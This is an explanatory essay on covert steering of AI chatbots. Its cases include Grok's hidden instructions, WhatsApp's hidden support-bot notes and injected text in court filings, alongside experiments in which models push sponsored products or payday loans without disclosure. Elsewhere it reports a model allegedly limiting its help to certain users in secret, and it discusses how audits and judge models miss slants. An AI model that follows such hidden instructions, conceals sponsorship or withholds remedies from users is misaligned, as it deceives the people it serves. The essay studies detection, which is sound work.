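# How much covert steering of AI models goes undetected? Selection bias in the known cases

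## What is covert steering, and why might the known cases mislead us?

Covert steering is a deliberate, undisclosed change that makes an AI model's answers favour someone's interests or views. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to answer whatever a user types. They now run chatbots, search summaries and customer-service assistants. The two parties best placed to steer a model are the developer, the company that trains it, and the operator, the company or person that builds a product on it. The operator also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally do not see. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a well-known case from May 2025, in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing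 up "white genocide", even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics.

Nobody needed special tools to see that something was wrong with Grok. Public cases like this one are an unreliable guide to covert steering as a whole, because a case becomes public only if somebody finds it.

Slant is any systematic tilt in a model's answers, intended or not. Covert steering is narrower and includes only deliberate tilts. Many slants are unintended. For example, developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a model that gets high ratings by agreeing with people learns to flatter them. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after it endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. The paper's term "hidden intentions" covers both such accidents and deliberate tilts, so a count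 of hidden intentions would include cases that aren't covert steering.

Disclosure also matters, because a company that announces that its assistant will not discuss legal questions has a policy that users can allow for. A borderline case dates from October 2026. Dan Saltman's company Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to and found 102 blocks of text, on 80 of the pages, that never appeared on screen. Most were harmless. Some, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, explained that refunds for a paid service go through the app store. But Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, singled out two. One told the AI not to recommend any data protection authority or regulator to users who could not delete their account because they had lost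 their phone or number. The other told it not to cite privacy law once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user had raised that law.

WhatsApp replied that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, which it did not want to offer legal advice. That reasonably explains the note about lawyers, which also referred users to a qualified professional. It explains the note about regulators less well, since naming a regulator is hardly legal advice and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users they can complain to one. Somebody wrote the note about regulators on purpose, users could not see it, and it withheld a remedy that might have been inconvenient for the company. That seems enough to meet the definition of covert steering, though the motive is inferred.

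### Where a slant can enter

A model first learns from a vast amount of data, much of it from the web. The developer decides what goes in, but anyone who publishes online may have written some of it. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that shapes how the model behaves. The developer controls this step, as does any operator who adapts a model that is free to download. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret modifications of AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard poisoned data at these two stages as an attacker's main route. They count nation-states and insiders among the likely attackers. Security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned data leaves no obvious traces in the finished model.

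The system prompt is far easier to change, since a sentence of plain English will do. It belongs to the operator, which is often the developer running its own chatbot. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental-health apps whose instructions had the model promote drug sales without telling users it was advertising. Outsiders can sometimes change a model's standing instructions too. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle of files meant to free OpenAI's coding agent Codex from its restrictions. The bundle also rewrites Codex's trusted instructions to make the agent advertise a third party's service.

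Many products also retrieve documents while they answer, and the model reads these along with the question. The operator chooses which sources to search, but other people write many of the documents. In August 2026 Masnick and Moody's blog Techdirt covered a plaintiff who had hidden instructions to AI tools in court filings. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier that white text on a white background could bias an AI summary of a brief without the judge seeing it. In such cases the developer and the operator may know no more about the hidden text than the user does.

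Covert steering doesn't take much skill. Srivastav and colleagues used ordinary prompting and two small off-the-shelf models to produce ten kinds of manipulative answer, from covert product promotion to political framing. If few cases are known, technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

### What makes a case crude

Crude steering is visible in a single answer, for example through off-topic remarks, obvious falsehoods or a readable instruction. A case can show one of these signs without the others. Subtle steering appears only on a few topics, or only when someone compares many answers.

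Most obviously, the shift can be very small. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of two clauses can be enough. For example, a speech that went down well but contained controversial claims sounds worse than one that contained controversial claims but went down well. The paper says that each such choice is defensible and that the resulting bias is "only detectable in aggregate".

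Another factor is leakage, in which a slant appears in answers to unrelated questions, as it did in Grok's reply about baseball. By contrast, the WhatsApp notes applied only to people who were locked out of an account or mentioned a lawyer, so someone asking how to change a profile picture would not have encountered them.

Finally, covert steering may not involve a readable instruction. A journalist can quote a sentence in a system prompt, but not a change to the model's internal numbers. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) illustrates how such a change can affect answers. A model from the Qwen family answered 100 questions, each with two source documents in both possible orders, and its answers followed one particular document 51.5% of the time. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state in a direction they had linked to the choice of source, the share rose to 74.7%. Pushing the opposite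 way cut it to 32.2%, while comparable pushes in a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The experiment was meant to study how models choose between sources, not to deceive users, but someone reading any one answer would have seen only a reply based on a real document.

The effects of the steering in the WhatsApp case were subtle. Users are unlikely to notice that a chatbot never mentions a regulator, because people rarely miss advice they did not know existed. The case counts as crude only because the instruction was available to read.

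Banerjee and Aarne call systematic ideological bias the least concerning form of subversion, because standard evaluations detect it relatively easily. That is plausible for a slant that runs across many political topics, which evaluators already test, but much less plausible for a slant about one company's products or a single law that nobody thought to include in the test.

### How cases come to light

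Users are by far the most numerous observers, but each sees mainly their own conversations, so they catch only the steering that is visible in a single answer.

Leaked or published prompts expose the instruction itself, whatever its effects. WhatsApp said its notes had appeared in the help pages because of a bug. Without that bug, Redact would have had no hidden text to find, and the chatbot's silence about regulators might have continued indefinitely. Some developers publish prompts by choice, as xAI did with Grok's after the May 2025 incident, according to The Decoder (2025). Reading prompts does not reveal a slant introduced through training.

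Visible reasoning is the intermediate text that some models write before their final answer, and it can reveal a hidden instruction or preference. Outsiders often cannot read it. Srivastav and colleagues could inspect the reasoning of the open model Qwen QwQ-32B, but not that of OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Opus, which did not return it.

Outside audits can in principle catch subtle cases, because auditors send a model many questions and compare the answers. Phan and colleagues did this with matched pairs of prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long and sweeping critique of Christianity when asked to, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique with many qualifications. Either answer might seem unremarkable on its own, but comparing such pairs across dozens of topics reveals a slant. The comparison cannot show whether anyone at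 OpenAI intended the difference, so it leaves open whether the slant is a result of covert steering.

Four statistical measures help us judge how far to trust an audit. Statistical power is the chance that a test finds an effect of a given size if it exists. Prevalence is the share of all examined items that have the property sought. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually have the property.

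A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, drops when the thing it looks for is rare, even if its error rates stay the same. Srivastav and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for needlessly restrictive answers. It caught 99% of them, and 82% of its flags were correct when half of all the answers were needlessly restrictive. If only one answer in twenty were, the same error rates would make fewer than one flag in five correct, and someone would have to sort out the false flags by hand.

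Insiders can reveal who made a change and why, which an audit cannot. They can report a small shift as easily as a large one, as long as they know about it and are willing to talk. Developers could also disclose changes themselves, but they first have to find them and then be willing to admit them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes in the Grok case. xAI gave this explanation after the replies were already news, and a disclosure that follows a scandal adds detail about a known case but doesn't reveal a new one.

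### The toupee fallacy

Most of these routes favour crude cases. This is a form of selection bias, which Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2026) explains as drawing wrong conclusions from a restricted data set. The toupee fallacy is a familiar example. Someone who believes that all toupees look fake has noticed only the bad ones, since a good toupee passes for hair. The encyclopedia entry *Toupée fallacy* relates this to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls "silent evidence".

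Recognising AI-written text is a different task from noticing a slant, but moderators who try to do it are in much the same position as someone who reads only about the known cases of covert steering. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), moderators on the discussion site Reddit said they recognised AI posts by repetitive language, factual errors and a tone that did not suit the community. They thought these methods mostly worked for the time being. But they would have had no reason to suspect a post with none of those marks, so they could not know from experience how many they had missed. Tests on material of known origin can measure how well people do. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, found an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, and concluded that people do not reliably do better than chance.

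A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Detection probability is the chance that someone discovers a case of a given kind within a stated period. Suppose that there are 100 cases of covert steering, that the 20 crude ones each have a detection probability of 0.8, and that the 80 subtle ones each have a detection probability of 0.05. On average the outcome is this:

| Kind of case | All cases | Detection probability | Known to the public | Still unknown |
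|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| Subtle | 80 | 0.05 | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | | 20 | 80 |

In this imaginary record, 16 of the 20 known cases (80%) are crude, although 80% of all cases are subtle. Even if every report were accurate, a careful reader would still conclude that covert steering is mostly crude. The reader might then reason that, because crude steering usually gets caught, the 20 known cases must be most of the total, when they are only a fifth of it.

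The result also depends on the period the chances cover. If 0.8 and 0.05 are constant yearly chances, then after five years the public would know nearly all of the crude cases and about 18 of the subtle ones, and the record would look far more balanced. But this assumes the evidence survives, which it may not. WhatsApp's hidden notes disappeared from all 80 pages between 15 and 18 October 2026, and outsiders can still check the wording on the account-deletion page because the Internet Archive had saved a copy. If an operator quietly deletes a system prompt that nobody has copied, outsiders have no such record to check.

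Estimating the total number of cases from the known ones would require knowing how likely each case was to be detected, and a list of discoveries does not include that information. To find out how many toupees go unnoticed, someone would need to examine hair that looks real and see how much of it is fake. Similarly, researchers can audit AI models that nobody suspects. They can also run a planted-slant test, in which they put a known slant into a model and measure how often auditors find it.

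## What gave away the cases that became public?

News coverage of the known cases usually explains how they were discovered. Eight episodes between February 2024 and October 2026, six of them involving Grok, left enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. In most of the eight, outsiders still can't tell whether anyone intended what users saw, so some may not be covert steering.

### Answers that looked wrong

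In February 2024 the image generator in Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. Users who asked for male popes or white Founding Fathers didn't get them either. The essay *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* takes this as a sign that something between the prompt and the picture was overriding what people wanted. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

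Google deliberately tuned its image generator, but it did not intend the pictures of Asian Nazis. It apparently wanted to avoid the opposite skew, in which a request for pictures of lawyers returns only men. Some people will call that ordinary quality control, and others a view about society that Google built into a product without saying so. Google admitted to the adjustment only after it had visibly overshot.

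The Grok episode of May 2025 unfolded much faster. According to xAI, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. A user who posted a video of a kitten playing with water drops then got a lecture about South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) records that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day, and that two other outlets confirmed it. *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them.

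xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May, which was already Friday in Europe, it blamed an "unauthorized modification". NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), a report from the Australian broadcaster ABC, says that the company attributed the change to an employee it chose not to name.

Most of the evidence about the cause comes from xAI, but its account has some independent support. According to The News Minute's *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, researchers got similar replies by putting a short instruction before ordinary questions, telling Grok to treat claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite a particular chant. Grok had also told users that it was under such an instruction, though Platformer warned against believing what a chatbot says about itself. Somebody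 evidently wrote the original instruction on purpose, but nobody outside xAI knows on whose behalf, or whether that person expected it to affect replies to unrelated posts, such as pictures of dogs.

A day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. xAI attributed this to a programming error.

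The events of July 2025 are harder to classify. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". xAI rewrote the bot's instructions over the weekend of 4 July. By 8 July, the day Grok began praising Hitler, users were complaining of a shift to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, connected the shift to new wording that told Grok to assume media viewpoints are biased.

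xAI took the bot offline for a time. In a statement quoted by Informed Comment (2025), it said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. On 12 July it gave a fuller explanation: a faulty code update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The rightward tilt looks intended, given what Musk had promised. There is no good evidence that anyone wanted the praise of Hitler.

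In November 2025 Grok started praising Musk extravagantly, for example by rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and users immediately shared the replies. Musk said that people had manipulated the bot with adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to make a model misbehave. That may explain some of the replies, since a leading question can make a model flatter almost anyone. A deliberate edit could also have produced them, and nobody has established which was the cause.

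### Instructions and reasoning that people could read

Grok's February 2025 case came out days after xAI released Grok 3, when a user asked the model who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. As eWeek reports, the list included an order to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change by 23 February, according to The Decoder (2025), and said the company had reversed it once users reported it.

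Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes more of Babuschkin's account. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. He added that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad the prompts were open. The wording of the instruction leaves little doubt about its author's aim, but we have only xAI's word that nobody senior wanted it.

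The effect of this instruction was fairly subtle, because an answer that names other spreaders of misinformation but leaves out two people looks ordinary, at least to someone who hasn't asked the question before. The user found the instruction because Grok printed it on request, but an operator can tell a model to refuse such requests.

The WhatsApp notes of October 2026 were also readable, in the code of public web pages. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that Redact read the notes but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody knows whether the bot ever obeyed them. Some of the less publicised notes were similar to the one about regulators. One described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number. Another told the bot to say that WhatsApp handles reports of abuse internally, and to give no further steps or timeframes.

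Redact found the first notes on 8 October and published on the 19th, but the public doesn't know when WhatsApp wrote them. They might have been there for days or for years. It probably also mattered that Redact's business is deleting people's data, which gave it a reason to be interested in a page about deleting accounts.

Visible reasoning exposed one more case. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within about two days users noticed in its displayed reasoning that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when asked for its opinion on contentious subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the system prompt that called for it, so he suspected that it was unintended. xAI later said that the model, when asked what it thought, had reasoned that it should match the views of its company or its owner. xAI then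 changed the prompt. If its explanation was right, nobody intended the slant. But a user who saw only the final answer would not have known that Grok had looked up Musk's views.

### What publishing the prompts changed

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that "are not caught by automated systems", as Gizmodo quotes it. Such a team would presumably be better at spotting another burst of off-topic replies than a slight bias in relevant ones.

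Publishing the prompts nearly caused a second incident. xAI let outsiders propose changes to them, and a programmer using the name ExistentialEnso proposed an instruction to treat "white genocide" as real, which an xAI engineer accepted. NZCity reports that xAI undid the change before it took effect on X. ExistentialEnso argued that a rogue employee could make such a change even more easily than a stranger could.

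In July, the published prompts let reporters link a shift in Grok's answers to particular new sentences within days. Publication also makes it harder to say whether the shift was covert, because anyone could look up the instruction to distrust the media, although few of the people reading Grok's replies would have done so.

Andrew Berry of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the publication of system prompts but told the ABC that it only scratched the surface. He suggested that a billionaire who wanted a chatbot to share his views could have it trained on some news sources and not others. That choice would not appear in the system prompt. Outsiders also have to trust that the text on GitHub is the text the bot receives, and that the company will keep publishing it. The essay on the Grok and Gemini affairs raised concerns about "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed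 Musk.

| Episode | What changed | What exposed it | How long that took | What the company said | Did anyone establish intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Diverse people appeared even where history or the user ruled them out | Absurd pictures | About three weeks from launch | Its tuning had overshot | For the tuning, yes; for the absurd results, no |
| Grok, February 2025 | An order to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | A user asked for the instructions | Less than a week after Grok 3's release | An employee acted without approval | For the instruction, yes; its backing inside xAI is unknown |
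| Grok, April 2025 | Softer answers about Musk and Trump | Tests that repeated old questions | Probably weeks | The prompt had not changed | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | An instruction about "white genocide" | Off-topic replies | Hours | Someone bypassed its review process | For the instruction, yes; the author is unknown |
| Grok, early July 2025 | New instructions, then praise of Hitler | Complaints of a tilt, then extreme posts | Days for the tilt, hours for the posts | A faulty code update caused the posts | The tilt looks intended; the posts do not |
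| Grok 4, July 2025 | Searches for Musk's opinions | Visible reasoning | About two days from release | The model inferred that it should match its company | No |
| Grok, November 2025 | Extravagant praise of Musk | Absurd replies | Days at most | Users had manipulated the bot | No |
| WhatsApp, October 2026 | Notes against mentioning regulators or privacy law | Hidden text in public pages | Unknown | A bug exposed notes meant for its support bot | For the notes, yes; the motive is an inference |

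### Slants that took measurement

The April 2025 episode is the least famous in the table. xAI had removed the February instruction, yet Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before, and it became more cautious on subjects such as climate change. In April tests, it no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as further training or adjusted probabilities for the words the model picks. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

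There are also innocent explanations, as xAI may have updated the model for other reasons, or Grok's searches may have returned different articles. In February users could quote a sentence, and xAI confirmed it, reversed it and explained it, but in April they could only point to a change in tone, and its cause has not been confirmed.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had been publicly available to download since January. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs and varied details in the requests that had nothing to do with the code. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no political detail, and in about 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

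No programmer could have spotted this from one answer. R1 wrote insecure code almost a fifth of the time anyway, so a flawed program for a Tibetan customer would have looked like an ordinary error. The flaws also had no visible connection with politics. CrowdStrike thought that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have unintentionally made it perform worse when certain words came up, and didn't accuse DeepSeek of planting the flaws. If so, the slant is harmful but isn't covert steering.

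In an analysis published in September 2025, The New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and compared thousands of answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Someone who asked only about abortion might have concluded that Musk's overhaul had moved Grok to the left overall.

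Users suspected a rightward tilt before the newspaper did, and had complained of one by 8 July. The newspaper established how large the shift was and on which subjects it occurred, which no number of screenshots could have shown. It also had unusual help, because Musk had announced which way he wanted to push Grok.

In 2026, Phan and colleagues reported a similar finding when they compared GPT-5.5's critiques of Christianity and Islam. Measurement has so far been good at detecting slants but poor at identifying who, if anyone, wanted them.

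### Did clumsiness give the others away?

Several commentators said at the time that the steering was noticed because it was clumsy. On 15 May 2025, a day after Grok's replies about South Africa, Molloy (2025) wrote in *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident* that the public was "just lucky" that Musk's team had acted in such a "ham-fisted way". Platformer argued that the irrelevance of the replies had all but guaranteed that the project would backfire on xAI, and expected later interventions to be "more subtle, relevant, and personalized". Two months later, after Grok praised Hitler, The Ringer (2025) called the result so cartoonish that it was easy to dismiss, and asked what would have happened if the tuning had been subtler. Musk had made a similar point about Gemini in 2024, when he said he was glad that Google had "overplayed their hand".

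These writers were reasoning from known cases, and none could point to a subtle edit that had escaped notice. The table doesn't include one either, because it contains only episodes that somebody noticed, but it does show how long discovery took and how much people learned afterwards. On the whole, slants that showed in single answers came out within hours or days, while those that took comparison to detect came out after weeks or months and were harder to explain. That fits the idea that steering gets caught when it is clumsy, but there are other possible explanations.

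#### Grok is easier to watch

Six of the eight episodes involve Grok, which is not the chatbot with the most users. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a conversation, and everyone reading the conversation sees the reply, so people notice odd answers to other people's questions. In a private assistant, the same instruction would have puzzled thousands of users separately, and some of them would have dismissed the odd answer and tried again.

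Grok's owner also draws attention to it. CBS News published an argument that Musk's public statements make it easy to trace Grok's behaviour to his beliefs, while people can only guess whether a similar failure at another company came from its leaders' views, fear of regulators or an accident. Rivals also have an interest in publicizing failures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly mocked xAI over the May replies, much as Musk had attacked Google.

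Gemini's pictures were as crude as anything Grok wrote, but people made them in private sessions, and the scandal took about three weeks to break, compared with a few hours for Grok. The difference is probably due in part to Grok's posts being public. It may also be because Gemini's problem showed most clearly when someone asked for a historical figure, whereas Grok's appeared under posts about almost anything.

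Comparing only episodes that involve Grok removes some of the difficulty, since its audience and notoriety changed little during the spring and summer of 2025. The "white genocide" replies drew national coverage within a day, and 404 Media's report on them is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Testers found the softening of Grok's answers about Musk only by deliberately looking for it, and xAI never explained it. So crudeness seems to affect detection even when attention stays about the same. But this compares only a handful of episodes, and the testers in April knew which questions to ask only because of the February scandal.

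WhatsApp's notes don't fit the publicity explanation, because they concerned a private support chat and a mundane subject. Redact found them without seeing any of the bot's answers.

Suspicion of hidden changes seems to extend beyond Musk's company. In June 2026 a Fortune headline said that Anthropic was accused of "secret sabotage" because its model Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. Withholding help from particular users differs from pushing a political view, and whether it counts as covert steering depends on what Anthropic had told them.

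#### Some of the crude cases were accidents

If the worst answers were mistakes, we can learn little from them about people who steer models on purpose. In an older case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting hate speech in 2016 because users manipulated it and its safeguards were poor, and the company shut it down. xAI gave a similar explanation for the July posts, as did Musk for the flattery in November. Neither company has much reason to volunteer that it meant to do something embarrassing, so these explanations deserve some suspicion.

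The cause of even the May replies was unclear at first. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that they might have come from faulty fine-tuning, which can make a model apply a newly learned pattern far too widely. He also considered whether xAI had adjusted Grok around the concept of white genocide itself, and said of that possibility, "One doesn't do that by accident". The next day, xAI attributed the replies to the prompt instead.

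Five of the episodes have been shown to involve a deliberate change: Gemini's tuning, the February and May instructions, the July rewrite and WhatsApp's notes. Three of these showed in the models' answers, and the other two came out because somebody read the instructions. Five cases are a small base for a general rule about clumsy steering, but they suggest that the rule needs two parts. A company can be clumsy about the effect, as xAI was in May, or about hiding the instruction, as WhatsApp was.

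The accidents are still a fair guide to which effects people notice, because users respond to what they see and not to the motive behind it. A deliberate slant that looked like the November flattery would presumably have become public just as fast. But we can learn little from the accidents about how skilled deliberate steerers are, since nobody in those cases was trying to avoid notice.

#### Perhaps steering is always blunt

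Companies might be unable to steer models subtly. If every attempt also changed unrelated answers, most attempts would become public, and the number of known cases would be close to the total.

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly. Riedl said that models can react unpredictably to secret instructions, especially ones that conflict with others. Steering can also be noticeable when the method is technically refined. In 2024 Anthropic found the internal features of its model Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. It released the result as a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, which advised a user who had ten dollars to spend the money on driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

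But Anthropic meant to make Claude obsessed, and xAI had apparently acted in a hurry. Guzdial thought a more careful change to Grok would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Wording also matters. Researchers imitated the May replies by instructing Grok *always* to treat the claims as true, whereas WhatsApp's note about privacy law came with a condition. Anyone could write either instruction in plain English, but only the first would be likely to disturb a conversation about baseball.

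The best evidence that steering isn't inherently blunt comes from experiments with advertising. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and found that, after a gentle hint from the operator, most would recommend a sponsored flight that was about twice the price of the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

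In the main experiment, the system prompt made the model an assistant on a flight-booking site and mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model had two flights with comparable schedules to offer, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. Each model went through 100 trials. On average, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Rates ranged from 17% for the small model Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

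In a second experiment, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. The ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials. In 72% of those, or about three in ten of all trials, they didn't clearly say that it was sponsored.

These answers need not look out of place, because the customer asks about flights and reads about flights, unlike someone who asks about baseball and reads about South Africa. A customer who checked another website would soon find the cheaper ticket. Still, a hint in plain English can change what a model recommends while it stays on the subject, so steering doesn't always reveal itself through leakage.

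Stronger instructions had stronger effects. When the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described financial trouble, the ten downloadable models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted these by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This method also counts warnings against the loans, but the overcount was below 2% in a manual check of 30 replies.

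Models differed in how often they advertised off topic. In another test, the user asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, and the system prompt instructed it to promote companies that sell study aids. Gemma 3 mentioned one in every trial. GPT-4o did so in only 4% of trials, although it had raised the sponsored flight in 79% of the booking conversations. GPT-4o, at least, advertised mainly where the advertising was relevant, which is also where a user would be least surprised to see it.

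When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' average rate of sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell to zero. But this helps only users who think to ask, and it works because a flight has a price that fits in a table. An equivalent request is harder to imagine for an answer about a politician.

The study also had trouble measuring a slant that its designers knew was there. Another model judged whether each reply concealed the sponsorship. At first, this judge was also shown the reasoning that preceded the reply, which contained the word "sponsoring", and it wrongly counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with roughly 96% in the original study. An auditor who made the same mistake with a real product would have reported that it was almost entirely honest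 about its advertising.

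## Do people notice when an assistant is slanted?

Someone using a slanted assistant usually can't tell what it would have answered without the slant. Researchers who add the slant themselves know what they changed, so they can ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything and check the replies against that.

### Secretly sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would take one about 20% of the time.

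Some participants used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they all said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias.

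| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to take sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same persuasive chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
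| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the chatbot to be subtle reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still 14 points higher than with the neutral chatbot, and the detection score fell by almost half. Only 14.6% of the people who used the subtle chatbot reported any bias, compared with 22.3% for the persuasive chatbot without labels. Salvi and colleagues recruited the groups with the labelled and the subtle chatbots about two weeks after the others, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single sample.

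Much of the persuasion seems to have come from making the other books sound worse. The models attached caveats to unsponsored books and described them flatly, and both were more closely associated with participants choosing sponsored books than any kind of praise was. When told to be subtle, the models mostly stopped using flat descriptions but kept many of the caveats. A customer who hasn't read a book can easily mistake a caveat about it for honest advice. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a real customer could have read reviews.

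The 35.1% score with labels is surprisingly low, given that these participants had been warned and could see which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled advertising doesn't count as bias. In that case, the question partly measured what people consider biased, and the scores understate how much they noticed.

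Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe their experiment with undisclosed advertising in chatbot answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. People can evidently feel that an assistant has influenced them without recognising an advertisement.

### Slanted political answers

People seem to be better at noticing political slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants asked it about two obscure political topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. They also divided a city's spare money among four services, with advice from the chatbot. Of those who talked to the liberal or conservative chatbot, 54% later said it was likely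 or definitely biased.

This figure is hard to interpret, however. Participants could answer "likely yes", "definitely yes", "likely no" or "definitely no", so people who guessed at random would have been right about half the time. The analysis of noticing also left out the answers of people who used the neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show how many of them called it biased too. Neutrality was also hard to achieve. On topics that liberals tend to support, the supposedly neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

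The chatbots' bias was also fairly overt on a standard political questionnaire. The neutral model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, while the conservative model declined on 6% and the liberal one on none. In the budget task, though, the bias appeared mainly as a difference in emphasis. The conservative chatbot talked more about safety and veterans, and the liberal one more about education and welfare. These are all normal topics in a discussion of a city budget, and all three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques.

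In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. The suggestions affected what participants wrote and what they said they believed afterwards, and most participants did not notice the bias. People may find it particularly hard to recognise a suggested sentence as somebody else's opinion, because they have to accept it before it becomes part of their text.

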